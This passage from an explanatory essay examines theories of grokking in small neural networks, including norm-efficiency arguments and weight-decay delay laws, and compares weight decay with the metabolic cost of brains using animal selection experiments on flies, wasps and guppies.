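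The following example assumes, beyond the theory itself, that each stored answer adds the same amount to the memorising circuit's P² and that the generalising circuit's P² equals that of 1,000 stored answers. The critical dataset size is then 1,000. With κ = 1.2, the ratio g/m is (D/1,000)^(3/2), so the circuits supply equal logits at 1,000 examples. The ratio is 8 to 1 at 4,000 examples, as in the simulation, and 1 to 8 at 250. Varma and colleagues' argument requires only that the ratio increase with dataset size, not that it follow this formula.

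That ratio does not depend on the penalty strength λ. Changing λ scales the penalty on both circuits equally, so it changes the best total logit but not which circuit produces a given logit with a smaller penalty. In the two-circuit model, raising λ from 0.005 to 0.05 lowers the best total logit from 8.8 to 6.6, while the split between the circuits stays at 8 to 1. More weight decay should therefore make grokking faster but leave the critical dataset size unchanged. Varma and colleagues tested this prediction by cutting the training data of networks that had already grokked.

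The prediction depends on both circuits having the same κ. If the memorising circuit's norm penalty rose more steeply with its logit than the generalising circuit's, memorisation could have the smaller penalty at small logits and the larger one at large logits. The break-even point would then depend on how large a logit the network can sustain under the penalty, and therefore on λ.

The argument also assumes that the rule needs nothing extra for each new example, which is true of addition but not of every task. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) studies networks that combine stored facts, for instance inferring that Anna's mother was born in Paris from the facts that Anna's mother is Beth and that Beth was born in Paris. A network that applies the rule still has to store the basic facts, and according to the paper it stores fewer than twice as many items as there are basic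 facts. With 2,000 basic facts, that is fewer than 4,000 items. A network that memorises must also store every conclusion in the training data, so its storage grows as conclusions are added. The relative efficiency of the two approaches therefore depends on the number of conclusions per basic fact. Increasing both in proportion does not change it, and the paper reports that dataset size on its own did not affect how quickly its networks grokked.

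### How long the delay lasts

In the two-circuit simulation, the length of the delay depends heavily on a starting value, 0.005, that Varma and colleagues picked by hand. Other researchers have tried to derive the delay from weight decay.

*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) gives about the smallest possible example. A model with three parameters computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ and is supposed to learn to add three numbers, but its only training example is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Any parameters that sum to 3 fit this example. The values (3, 0, 0) fit, but they give 3 instead of 6 for 1 + 2 + 3. The values (1, 1, 1) add any three numbers correctly and have the smallest norm of all the solutions, √3 compared with 3 for (3, 0, 0).

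Suppose the model has reached (3, 0, 0). The training loss now keeps the sum of the parameters close to 3 but does not otherwise constrain them. Weight decay shrinks the difference between the parameters and (1, 1, 1) by the fraction ηλ at each step. If ηλ is 0.001, that difference falls to a tenth of its value about every 2,300 steps, and the error on 1 + 2 + 3 falls with it, while the training loss hardly changes.

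The example works because the solution with the smallest norm happens to be the right rule. If the single training example had been 2 + 1 + 0 = 3, the smallest-norm solution would have been (1.2, 0.6, 0), and weight decay would have led the model to a wrong answer in the same gradual way. A norm penalty produces generalisation only where the rule fits the data with a smaller norm than the alternatives, and the efficiency argument is meant to show that this is true of modular addition.

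Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that the same two phases occur for a wide class of training losses when the weight decay λ is very small. The network first fits the data as if there were no weight decay. After a time of order 1/λ, it drifts along the set of solutions toward lower norm.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, turn this into a formula. If the training loss no longer pushes on the parameters, each step multiplies the norm by 1 − ηλ, so after t steps the norm has shrunk by a factor of about e^(−ηλt). The time it takes to get from the memorising solution's norm to the generalising solution's norm is then

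delay ≈ (1/ηλ) · log(‖θ_mem‖ / ‖θ_gen‖)

With ηλ = 0.001, the norm takes about 1,100 steps to fall to a third of its value. Halving λ doubles the delay. The delay depends much less on how far the norm has to fall, and a fall to a ninth would take only twice as long as a fall to a third. Truong and colleagues state the law for squared norms and up to a constant factor, so it predicts how the delay changes with λ and the norm ratio but not its exact length.

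The derivation equates a falling norm with approaching the rule. But shrinking every parameter of a memorising network equally would only weaken its memorised answers, so something else has to move it toward the rule. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, makes the formula more precise for models whose output is linear in their parameters. In these models, the delay depends only on the part of the parameters that affects new inputs but not the training examples. It equals (1/ηλ) times the logarithm of the factor by which this part must shrink before its effect is negligible. In the three-number example, the total norm is within about 1% of its final value after 2,300 steps, yet the error on 1 + 2 + 3 is still a tenth of what it was.

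Kim also finds that the delay depends on how the training method applies the penalty. Momentum carries a share β of each step over into the next. With momentum, a penalty included in the loss acts 1/(1 − β) times as fast as one applied separately with the same λ, which is ten times as fast at β = 0.9.

In a small network learning addition modulo 17, Kim varied η, λ and β together, and the time to reach 90% test accuracy changed almost exactly in proportion to (1 − β)/ηλ, as predicted. All the runs used the same data split and starting parameters. But the hidden part, as Kim had measured it before generalisation began, shrank several times more slowly than the theory predicts. This suggests that the network was still changing its internal features, which are fixed in the theory.

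### A sweep over eight values of weight decay

Truong and colleagues tested their law on one-layer transformers that trained on half of all sums modulo 97, with η = 0.001. They used eight values of λ and ten random seeds for each:

| λ | Runs that grokked | Mean steps to grok | Squared norm when memorised | Squared norm afterwards | Adjusted delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,808 | 15,060 | – |
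| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,686 | 11,877 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 | 1,942 | 625 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 10,272 | 970 | 530 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 6,225 | 568 | 447 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 | 266 | 434 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | 599 | 602 | – |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – | – | 232 | – |

The last column is the delay multiplied by λ and divided by the logarithm of the ratio of squared norms. If the law is right, this value should be the same in every row, and it would be 500 if nothing opposed the decay. The four values lie on either side of 500, which is reasonably good agreement for a formula with nothing fitted to the data. But they fall steadily, by about 30% in all, as λ rises from 0.1 to 1. Truong and colleagues consider the values stable enough to confirm the law. The steady fall suggests instead that the delay depends on λ in some way the formula omits.

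The failures at low λ provide little evidence about the law, because the runs were too short. Truong and colleagues attribute the failures to the lack of a gap between the two norms, but they measured the second norm in those rows on networks that had not yet generalised. The runs lasted 15,000 steps. If the norm has to fall about as far as it did at λ = 0.1, the law implies a delay of around 100,000 steps at λ = 0.01 and around a million at λ = 0.001. The squared norm at λ = 0.01 fell by 19%, close to the fall expected over 15,000 steps from the decay measured at λ = 1.

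The formula's failure at high λ is more informative. At λ = 2 the network never builds up a large norm, so there is no gap to close and the formula gives a delay of about zero. In fact, seven runs did not grok and the other three needed more than 40,000 steps. The formula assumes that the network has already memorised the training data, so it does not apply when weight decay interferes with learning itself. This interference was extreme with plain stochastic gradient descent. At λ = 1, where all ten AdamW runs grokked, it shrank the network's weights almost to zero before the network had learned anything.

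Truong and colleagues' measurements of the norm support the basic picture. In ten runs at λ = 1, the squared norm fell almost exactly exponentially, at 0.14% per step. They compare this with ηλ, which is 0.1%, and conclude that AdamW speeds up the decay. But weight decay alone shrinks the squared norm by 2ηλ, or 0.2% per step, so the measured decay is slower than that, as expected if the training loss holds some of the parameters in place.

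The formula is less accurate when the task or the learning rate changes. Multiplication modulo 97 took 3,320 steps to generalise after memorisation, compared with 950 for addition. Truong and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger norm of the memorised multiplication table. But the squared norm fell by a factor of 24 for multiplication and 14 for addition, and the logarithms of those factors differ by only about 20%, far too little to explain a delay three and a half times as long. Cutting the learning rate η from 0.002 to 0.0001 should have made grokking 20 times slower, but it became about 120 times slower.

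In 15 runs on sparse parity, the kind of task that Pearce and colleagues set with their thirty binary digits, the norm rose after the network had fit the data. The networks generalised no later than they memorised, which is consistent with the law, since it predicts no delay when the norm does not fall. The logarithmic formula applies only while the norm is free to shrink. When Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) held the norm fixed in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, the delay grew exponentially with its chosen value.

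### A disagreement about data

The efficiency theory and the norm-separation law predict opposite effects from shrinking the training set. Otherwise they look complementary, since the efficiency theory explains which circuit the network ends up using and the norm-separation law explains how long that takes.

If memorising fewer examples takes less norm, as the efficiency theory claims, then a smaller dataset brings the norms of the memorising and generalising solutions closer together. Under the norm-separation law, the network then has less distance to cover and should grok sooner, but under the two-circuit model it should grok later. For instance, lowering the memorising circuit's P from 2 to 1.2 in the two-circuit model cuts the leftover incentive for the generalising circuit from 0.063 to 0.025, because memorisation fits the data with less norm and leaves less to gain from generalising.

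Experiments support the two-circuit model over the norm-separation law. Varma and colleagues note that the time to grok rises faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks, which Power and colleagues had observed earlier. They list the steepness of this rise as an open puzzle, but their two-circuit model does predict that grokking takes longer on smaller datasets. The norm-separation law predicts the opposite, so some other effect of small datasets would have to outweigh the one it describes.

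### Why the rule is slow, and why nothing lies in between

These models do not explain why a network learns the rule more slowly than the answers. The two-circuit simulation assumes this slowness, and the norm-separation law measures time only from memorisation onward. Varma and colleagues accept that very large starting parameters can cause the delay in other kinds of task, but they expect a different cause in modular arithmetic and do not know what it is.

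*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) offers a possible explanation for why memorisation comes first. Its analysis shows that a network's hidden layers can learn useful features only after the network has memorised, because until then the corrections that training sends back from the output to those layers carry no meaningful information. If so, memorisation is a step towards learning the rule, and it is misleading to picture two independent circuits racing each other. The argument does not by itself explain why the second stage should take thousands of steps.

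The delay may also have no single cause. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) derive its length in a model simple enough to solve exactly. They find that starting values, signal strength, weight decay, sample size and input dimension can produce similar learning curves through different mechanisms. This weakens any argument based on the shape of a curve, including one that relies on the resemblance between the two-circuit simulation and a real training run.

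Varma and colleagues' theory also depends on a gap between the two kinds of circuit. If a task allowed a range of solutions, each slightly more general, more efficient and slower to learn than the last, a network could move through them one by one and its test accuracy would climb gradually. Varma and colleagues expect something like this in language models, which need many circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on that vary widely in learning speed and efficiency.

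Even modular addition has at least one intermediate solution between memorising a list of answers and learning the complete rule. Varma and colleagues mention in a footnote that some networks memorise in a way that gives a + b and b + a the same answer. Such a network has learned a small part of the rule. Trained on 30% of all pairs, it could answer about 30% of the unseen ones correctly because it had seen them the other way round. Varma and colleagues count this as memorisation and say that the difference does not matter for their analysis. Their theory takes it from observation that the task has few other intermediate solutions, and does not explain why.

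## How a norm penalty differs from an energy cost

Weight decay penalizes parameter norm, while an animal has to live within an energy budget. Penalties and budgets are nearly interchangeable mathematically, which is the best argument for the comparison. The differences lie in what sets the strength of the penalty, what a larger norm or greater energy use brings in return, and what the norm measures.

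### Budgets and prices

Suppose training with a penalty of strength λ settles at the parameters θ*. No small change lowers the total loss there, so the slope of the cross-entropy and the slope of the penalty cancel:

∇(cross-entropy) + λθ* = 0

The penalty can be replaced with a limit that keeps ½‖θ‖² from exceeding its value at θ*. The standard conditions for an optimum under a limit contain the same equation, with a multiplier in place of λ, and θ* satisfies them when the multiplier equals λ. Franke, Koehler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Deep Learning Optimization through Constrained Parameter Regularization*, use this argument to show that a penalty and a suitable limit have the same candidate solutions. The multiplier is a shadow price, which is how much the objective would improve if the limited resource increased by one unit. In the two-circuit model with λ = 0.005, one more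 unit of squared norm would lower the cross-entropy by about 0.0025, which is λ/2 because the penalty applies to half the squared norm.

It still matters whether λ or the norm limit is fixed. With λ fixed, the squared norm in the two-circuit model falls from 113 to 35 as the rule takes over. If a limit held it at 113 instead, the best mix of circuits would use all of it, the total logit would rise from 7.4 to about 17.9, and the shadow price would drop from 0.0025 to about 0.0000002. The rule takes over in both cases, so the efficiency argument doesn't require a falling norm. Networks still grokked in the experiments where Truong and colleagues held the norm fixed.

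The value of energy to an animal depends on the food supply. Suppose the animal can turn E units of spare energy into 10√E offspring. One more unit is then worth 5/√E offspring, which is 1 when E is 25 and 2.5 when E is 4. In a bad year, the same brain tissue therefore means forgoing two and a half times as many offspring, even though it uses the same amount of energy. λ doesn't change in this way, because a person chooses it. The tiny networks in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* grokked much more often at some values of λ than at others, so a task's grokking rate can only be given for a particular level of regularisation.

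λ is usually fixed, but it doesn't have to be. Franke and colleagues' method gives each parameter matrix its own norm limit and a multiplier that starts at zero, rises while the norm exceeds the limit, and falls back towards zero when the norm is below it. With this method, a small GPT-2 language model matched the score it reached under weight decay in two-thirds of the training. A norm penalty can therefore respond to scarcity. But if one matrix stays below its limit, the limits on the others do not rise, whereas energy that an animal's gut saves can go to its brain.

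The training method can also change the kind of limit. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove that if AdamW settles when each step uses all the data, it settles at a candidate optimum under a different limit, in which no single parameter may exceed 1/λ in absolute size. The parameters then share no budget, because one large parameter leaves the others as much room as before. The theorem may not describe actual grokking runs well. At λ = 1 the limit is 1, and the squared norm of 266 in the sweep over weight decay means that at most 266 of a transformer's many thousands of parameters could reach it. By the theorem, the rest could stay below the limit only if small changes to them no longer affected the cross-entropy.

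### Spending that enlarges the budget

In the brain model, skills bring in food, so the budget depends on how the animal has spent its energy so far. Growing ordinary body tissue can enlarge it too. González-Forero and colleagues set energy use at rest to K · e · M^β, where M is body mass, e is the fraction of the maximum energy that the animal obtains, and K and β are constants. An extra kilogram of tissue then leaves more energy for growth if

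K · e · β · M^(β−1) > upkeep of that kilogram

Ordinary tissue meets this condition most easily because its upkeep is about a tenth of the brain's. The model's females therefore put on a lot of body mass while selection favours a large brain, since the extra body helps supply the brain's energy. Brain tissue can also raise e through skill.

An animal that feeds itself well has more energy to spend, but the loss has no term that lowers the penalty coefficient λ or allows a network more parameter norm when its circuits perform well. In fact, a network that fits its data well has less to gain from more norm, because its cross-entropy is already close to zero.

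Networks have a different feedback, through the learning signal, because small parameters receive small gradients. If an output is the product of two parameters, u and v, and s is the rate at which the cross-entropy falls as the output rises, then plain gradient descent changes u at a rate proportional to sv − λu, and v at a rate proportional to su − λv. If u and v start out equal, both grow when s is larger than λ and shrink towards zero when it is smaller. This plausibly explains why λ = 1 wiped out the networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. Almost no brain evolves under some conditions in the brain model too, but there the reason is that the animal cannot obtain enough energy to support skills.

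### The same work at any weight size

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition modulo 31. Each network has 62 inputs, two layers of 256 neurons and 31 outputs, so a single answer takes

62 × 256 + 256 × 256 + 256 × 31 = 89,344 multiplications

An ordinary dense network carries out every multiplication, however small the weight, so the number of multiplications is the same before and after grokking. Multiplying by 0.001 takes a computer as long as multiplying by 10, so smaller weights save neither time nor electricity. Enforcing a limit on the norm takes a little extra computation, and Franke and colleagues measured an increase in running time of up to 6%.

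The amount of computation falls only if somebody removes neurons. In Sager and colleagues' standard networks, about 84 of the 256 neurons in the first layer had almost no outgoing weight. The researchers could delete 62% of the layer, starting with the smallest neurons, before test accuracy fell below 90%. With 97 neurons left, computing an answer takes 38,782 multiplications, less than half as many as before.

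An animal has to supply energy to tissue it does not use. An idle neuron in a network incurs almost no penalty, so weight decay gives no reason to remove it, and it may later be useful. When Sager and colleagues retrained networks from addition to subtraction, the networks took about 650 epochs with their idle neurons and about 1,200 without them. In an animal, the benefit of such spare capacity would have to outweigh the energy used to maintain it until it was needed.

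### One function, two norms

Two sets of weights can compute the same function but have different norms. A ReLU neuron outputs zero when its input is negative and passes a positive input on unchanged. With an incoming weight of 4 and an outgoing weight of 1, it contributes 1 × max(0, 4x), or 4 · max(0, x). With weights of 2 and 2, it contributes 2 × max(0, 2x), which is the same. The squared norms are 16 + 1 = 17 and 4 + 4 = 8. The energy a brain uses, by contrast, does not depend on how we describe its tissue.

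Weight decay removes much of the ambiguity. For a given product of the two weights, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal. Under plain gradient descent, the difference between the squares shrinks by a fraction of about 2ηλ per step, whatever the data. With ηλ = 0.001, the gap of 15 between the squared weights, 16 and 1, halves about every 350 steps. Once the weights are balanced, the norm is a fair measure of how strongly the neuron contributes. Until then, part of a fall in norm may come from balancing alone, which doesn't change what the network computes.

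The comparison is weaker still for networks with normalisation layers. These layers rescale the signals that reach them to a standard spread, so doubling all the weights in front of one leaves its output unchanged. Penalising those weights therefore cannot make the function simpler, and van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, found that the penalty affects the effective learning rate instead. If the weights are ten times as large, their gradients are a tenth as large, and a step also has to be ten times as long to turn the weights through the same angle. The effective learning rate is therefore roughly η/‖θ‖², here a hundredth of what it was. In an experiment in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018), the weights grew enough without weight decay to cut the effective learning rate by a factor of ten over the first 50 epochs. Weight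 decay helps such a network by keeping it able to learn quickly, and no one proposes that the metabolic cost of a brain does the same.

Truong and colleagues found that in a one-layer transformer with normalisation layers, the total norm at the moment of grokking varied by 15 to 17% with the size of the training set. The norm of the final matrix, which produces the logits and has no normalisation after it, varied by only 3 to 5%. Holding the norm of any one group of parameters above its usual value delayed grokking by at most about a factor of two. When they removed the normalisation layers, the total norm again strongly affected the time to grok.

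The choice of norm is also a convention. Tikeng Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, produced grokking with penalties on the sum of the parameters' absolute values and on the nuclear norm, which favours matrices with a simple structure. They also found that without weight decay the Euclidean norm often grew while the network generalised. An experimenter can choose which quantity to penalise, whereas an animal's tissues all run on energy from food.

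### The price each neuron faces

Sager and colleagues found that the same parameter norm can support circuits of substantially different sizes. If norm were to a network what energy is to a brain, a given norm ought to support a circuit of roughly a given size. They trained networks from the same starting weights, on the same data and with the same λ. Some used the standard method, Adam with the penalty included in the gradient. In others, they rescaled the gradients so that every neuron in the first layer received a learning signal of the same size.

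The standard networks used about 154 of the 256 neurons, and those with equal signals used about 254. (These are effective numbers, calculated as the square of the sum of the neurons' outgoing norms divided by the sum of the squared norms. If 154 neurons have equal outgoing norms and the rest have norms of zero, the effective number is 154.) Both kinds of network added by the same trigonometric method, and their parameter norms were almost identical, at 26.1 and 26.7. Equal signals lowered test accuracy from 99.8% to 97.6%. In biological terms, one animal would have 65% more working neurons than another with nearly the same ability and food intake.

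The cause is that this version of Adam adds λ times the weight to the gradient and then scales the sum to a standard step size. Suppose a weight is 0.1 and λ is 0.001, so the decay term is 0.0001. If the gradient is 0.001, the decay hardly matters. If the gradient is 0.00001, nearly the whole step moves the weight towards zero. Decay can therefore have very different effects on two neurons with equal weights and the same λ.

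Sager and colleagues checked this explanation by changing the gradient and the decay separately, with five runs of each kind:

| Change to each neuron's update | Effective neurons | Nearly unused | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 155 | 84 | 99.5% |
| Gradients made equal in size | 254 | 0 | 97.6% |
| Only the decay rescaled, by the inverse factor | 254 | 0 | 97.9% |
| Gradient and decay rescaled together | 147 | 92 | 99.6% |

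Only the ratio of gradient to decay made a difference. The researcher chooses λ, but the learning rule determines how strongly it affects each neuron. Other terms, including a small constant in Adam's formula, can take the place of the decay. In the brain model, however, a kilogram of brain needs the same energy for upkeep whatever it learns.

The standard networks started out using nearly all their neurons, and the effective number was still above 99% of the layer by about epoch 100, when they had fitted the training data. By the time they grokked, between epochs 1,250 and 1,500, it had fallen to between 59% and 67%. The networks with equal signals grokked without this drop, so learning the rule did not require using fewer neurons. The drop therefore should not be read as a brain trimming its waste and generalising as a result.

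The same condition applied to units in a language model with 30 million parameters, which Sager and colleagues trained on simple stories. When they used Adam with the penalty in the gradient, 24% of the units in the model's feed-forward layers ended up nearly unused. When they adjusted each unit's decay to the size of its gradient, keeping the average decay the same, only 1.3% did, and the loss on new text fell slightly, from 1.378 to 1.367. AdamW, which applies the decay separately, left 0.9% nearly unused and reached a loss of 1.330. The idle units were a by-product of the training method, and the versions with fewer of them had lower loss. The researchers did not test for grokking, so their results don't show whether weight decay favours rules over memorised text in such a model.

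### Learning rules that never generalise

Some learning rules can fit the training data without going on to generalise, even with weight decay. Sager and colleagues tried feedback alignment, which replaces part of the gradient calculation with fixed random connections, and sign-SGD, which keeps only the sign of each component of the gradient. With weight decay at λ = 0.001, both fitted all the training data, but test accuracy was still near zero after 15,000 epochs. Standard training always generalised at this λ.

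Their explanation concerns the directions in which a fitted network can change without altering its training outputs. A true gradient does not oppose weight decay in these directions, so the surplus weight shrinks away, as in the three-number example. A signal that only approximates the gradient may keep pushing the weights along them. If it pushes with constant strength b, the weight in that direction stops shrinking at b/λ, which is 10 for b = 0.01 and λ = 0.001. At the end of training, the norm left in these directions averaged between 5.3 and 8.5 for the rules that generalised, and lay between 26 and 135 for those that did not.

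In a further experiment, Sager and colleagues mixed a fixed random push into the gradient and gradually reduced its share across runs, raising the cosine between the signal and the true gradient from 0.4 to 0.95. Final test accuracy rose from 0 to 98%. The surplus norm early in training did not reliably predict which of these runs would grok, so other factors probably matter too.

The comparison with biology holds fairly well here. An energy cost alone does not determine what evolves either, since selection can only act on the variation that mutations supply. In González-Forero's later model, the brain grew because the mutations that enlarged it also tended to increase fertility. With other patterns of mutation, the same energy costs could have produced a different outcome.

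### When the general solution is the cheap one

Most models of animal learning assign the higher cost to the flexible ability, whereas in grokking the general circuit has the smaller penalty. Unless something explains this reversal, an energy cost and a norm penalty favor opposite kinds of solution.

The number of distinct situations might account for it. Suppose a separate response to each situation costs s, and a general mechanism costs a fixed amount F plus r per situation, with r smaller than s. For N situations the two are equally expensive when

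N = F / (s − r)

With F = 1,000, s = 1 and r = 0, the break-even point is again 1,000. An animal facing 20 kinds of food and predator would do better with 20 fixed responses, while a network that trains on 3,830 sums would do better with the rule. On this view, the same principle applies to animals and networks, and they differ only in which side of the break-even point they tend to be on. For a network, that point is the critical dataset size.

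Researchers can test this directly in networks by removing training data. Varma and colleagues took networks that had already grokked and trained them further on only part of the data. When that part was small enough, test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. As the argument predicts, the networks went back to memorising even though the general circuit was already fully formed.

A large number of examples is not enough to favour a general method, however. Varma and colleagues also trained networks on random answers, where no rule exists, and the norm needed for a given logit kept rising with the number of examples. The advantage of a general method depends on how many situations a single mechanism can cover. Foods that each need a different treatment would not favour a general method, however large N becomes.

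The biological models offer weaker support. In Dridi and Lehmann's model, learning does better relative to inherited responses as challenges become more numerous, but this is because the inherited list runs out of memory slots. The model leaves out the energy that either option uses. González-Forero and colleagues' model cannot be used to test the argument because it does not distinguish facts from rules.

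The reversal also pairs up the options questionably, because an inherited response that uses little energy need not resemble a memorised table. An animal that eats more when its reserves run low follows one fixed rule in many situations, most of them new to it. Similarly, a network that has grokked addition applies a fixed procedure to every pair of numbers and doesn't need to learn anything more. The biological contrast is mainly between responses that change with experience and responses that do not, whereas the contrast in grokking is between a table and a formula. Separating the two contrasts removes some of the reversal and some of the need to explain it.

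A norm penalty also differs from an energy cost in whether its size affects which option is better. Suppose a general ability brings an animal three more offspring but uses ten more units of energy. The ability is worth having only if a unit of energy is worth less than 0.3 offspring, so a change in the value of energy can reverse the choice. In modular addition, the two circuits both answer every training example correctly, so the one that needs less norm is preferable at any positive λ. The comparison with brains is therefore closest where two mechanisms serve an animal equally well and differ only in how much energy they use.

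### One network and many animals

González-Forero and colleagues model natural selection as a contest between a resident strategy and a rare mutant. A strategy's expected number of offspring per lifetime is the sum, over all ages, of the chance of surviving to that age times the birth rate at that age. A strategy is a likely end point of evolution if no mutant can do better against it. In the version where each female gets her food without competitors or partners, finding such a strategy reduces to maximising a single quantity. Their software does this by following the quantity's gradient, much as training follows the gradient of the loss. If the food a female obtained depended on other animals' skills, the best strategy would depend on what the others did, and the problem would become a game. In a grokking experiment, by contrast, the training data do not change with what the network learns.

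A norm penalty and an energy cost differ more in how the efficient solution is reached than in the mathematics of that solution. In Varma and colleagues' account, a memorizing circuit and a general circuit exist in the same network, and training gradually shifts norm from the first to the second. A general circuit at a hundredth of its final strength already lowers the loss a little, so training can keep strengthening it. An animal with a hundredth of a general ability may gain nothing from it and still have to supply the tissue with energy. In that case, selection can reach the better solution only if the intermediate stages are themselves useful or if the tissue first evolves for another reason.

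Training and natural selection also reward different things. A network's training loss doesn't include test examples, so failing on them doesn't raise a memorising circuit's loss. If that circuit fits the training data as well as one that has learned the rule, only the norm penalty, or some less visible bias of gradient descent, can favour the rule. But an animal that fails in a new situation may starve or be eaten. Selection therefore directly favours coping with new situations, provided they come up often enough over the generations, and it would do so even if brain tissue used no energy.

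## Experiments and measurements on the cost of learning in animals

González-Forero and colleagues' model of brain evolution separates the energy used for upkeep, learning and memory. Only the energy for learning and memory could resemble the norm of a memorising circuit, which rises with every stored answer. A brain that used the same energy to hold ten memories as ten thousand could still use a lot of energy, but nothing in it would correspond to the rising penalty in the weight-decay account of grokking. Biologists have good measurements of the energy used for upkeep, but poor ones of the energy used by individual memories.

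### Energy use at rest and during thought

Herculano-Houzel divided the brain's glucose use by its number of neurons in the mouse, rat, squirrel, macaque, baboon and human. The number of neurons varies 1,213-fold across these species, but glucose use per neuron varies only 1.4-fold. It averages about 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, or 516 kilocalories a day for a human brain with 86 billion neurons. The sample is small, and within each brain a neuron in the cerebral cortex uses nearly 20 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum. Still, the result supports the assumption that a brain's energy needs grow in proportion to its number of neurons. Energy use per gram falls almost threefold from mouse to human, so a model that assumes the same maintenance energy per kilogram, like González-Forero's, is reliable only for animals with similar brains.

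Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025) confirm in their review, *The metabolic costs of cognition*, that a mental task adds only about 5% to the brain's resting energy use, which is less than one watt on top of roughly 17. Memory may use more energy than this increase suggests, because the resting level includes work unrelated to the current task. Jamadar and colleagues count memory consolidation, the process that makes new memories last, as part of that work.

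Longman, Stock and Wells (2017), in *A trade-off between cognitive and physical performance*, tested whether brain and muscle compete for fuel. Sixty-two male student rowers rowed as hard as they could for three minutes. In another session they studied a list of 75 words for three minutes and then wrote down as many as they could remember, and in a third they studied a list while rowing. Doing both at once reduced their average power from 390 to 340 watts (an average fall of 12.6%) and their average recall from 29.1 to 26.3 words (an average fall of 9.7%). Longman and colleagues interpret the smaller fall in recall as support for the "selfish brain" hypothesis that the brain secures fuel for itself before the muscles.

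The experiment shows that people do worse at two demanding tasks when they combine them, but energy is an unlikely reason. If studying words takes less than one extra watt, it can hardly explain a 50-watt loss in rowing power. Divided attention would have the same effect, and tiredness might too, because in the combined session the rowers wrote down their words straight after the row. Percentage losses in watts and in words are also on different scales, so comparing them cannot show which organ had priority. Longman and colleagues call the mechanism unclear.

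### Breeding flies and wasps for better learning

Selection experiments can show whether genes that improve learning also harm other traits. Researchers breed from the best learners for many generations and compare the descendants with unselected lines in the same laboratory. If the same side effect appears in several independent lines, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

In *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) describe lines of fruit flies that they had bred from a population caught in Basel in 1999. The flies could lay their eggs on orange or pineapple jelly, one of which contained bitter quinine. Several hours later they were given both jellies again without the quinine, and selection favoured flies that still avoided the one that had been bitter. Within 20 generations the selected lines learned faster and remembered for longer. According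 to *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, a review of such experiments, the improvement in at least one set of populations extended to a task with different stimuli and a different behaviour.

Mery and Kawecki (2003) found that larvae from fly lines bred for better learning competed less well than larvae from unselected lines. The larvae had not yet had to learn anything about where to lay eggs, so the disadvantage comes from having the ability, whether or not the animal uses it. Flies bred for learning also had shorter lives, and Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that long-lived flies were almost 40% worse at learning when young.

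It is less clear that energy is the reason. *Adaptation to Abundant Low Quality Food Improves the Ability to Compete* notes that selection for fast development, disease resistance and resistance to parasitic wasps has also produced flies that compete less well. Weak competition may therefore be a common side effect of intense selection rather than a sign that learning takes a lot of energy. An experiment that started from diet rather than learning fits an energy explanation better. In *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008), flies that had evolved on poor food became worse at learning, the reverse of Liu and colleagues' "intelligence from starvation".

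Other species give weaker or mixed results. In *What are the costs of learning?*, parasitic wasps bred for fast learning did not differ from control lines in lifespan, fat, body size or number of eggs. The only sign that fast learning carried a small disadvantage was that the wasps' learning ability slowly declined after selection stopped. The wasps lived in comfortable conditions, though, and the energy used for learning may matter only when food is short. *The quick are the dead* mentions a selection experiment on worms in which males bred for better learning survived less well but fathered more offspring. In its own study of wild pheasants, birds that were slow to reverse a learned association survived longer. This is a correlation, and the researchers did not measure how much energy the fast and slow learners used.

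### Breeding guppies for larger brains

Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues selected guppies directly for brain size. They started with three stocks of 75 pairs and bred one large-brained and one small-brained line from each. Since they could weigh a brain only after killing the fish, they let each pair breed first, then weighed the parents' brains and used the offspring of those with the largest or smallest brains for their body length. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that by the fifth generation, the large-brained and small-brained lines differed by 15.4% in relative brain size and by 11.9% in number of neurons.

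The large-brained fish had smaller guts and tended to have fewer offspring. A follow-up, *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity*, tested whether these fish made up for their smaller guts by eating more readily or digesting more efficiently. They did neither, and large-brained females grew more slowly over their first ten weeks.

The guppy experiment is better evidence for a trade-off between brain and gut than any comparison of species, because a species' diet can affect both organs, whereas all the guppies came from the same stock and ate the same food. However, it applies to only one population of fish. The cichlids of Lake Tanganyika show the same pattern, but the comparison of 100 mammal species does not, and Scientific American's *Expensive Organs* adds that comparisons among primates do not support the trade-off either. Leslie Aiello, whose hypothesis the guppies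 seem to confirm, told National Geographic in *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that she was concerned about extending the conclusion beyond guppies and would like to see similar experiments in mammals such as mice.

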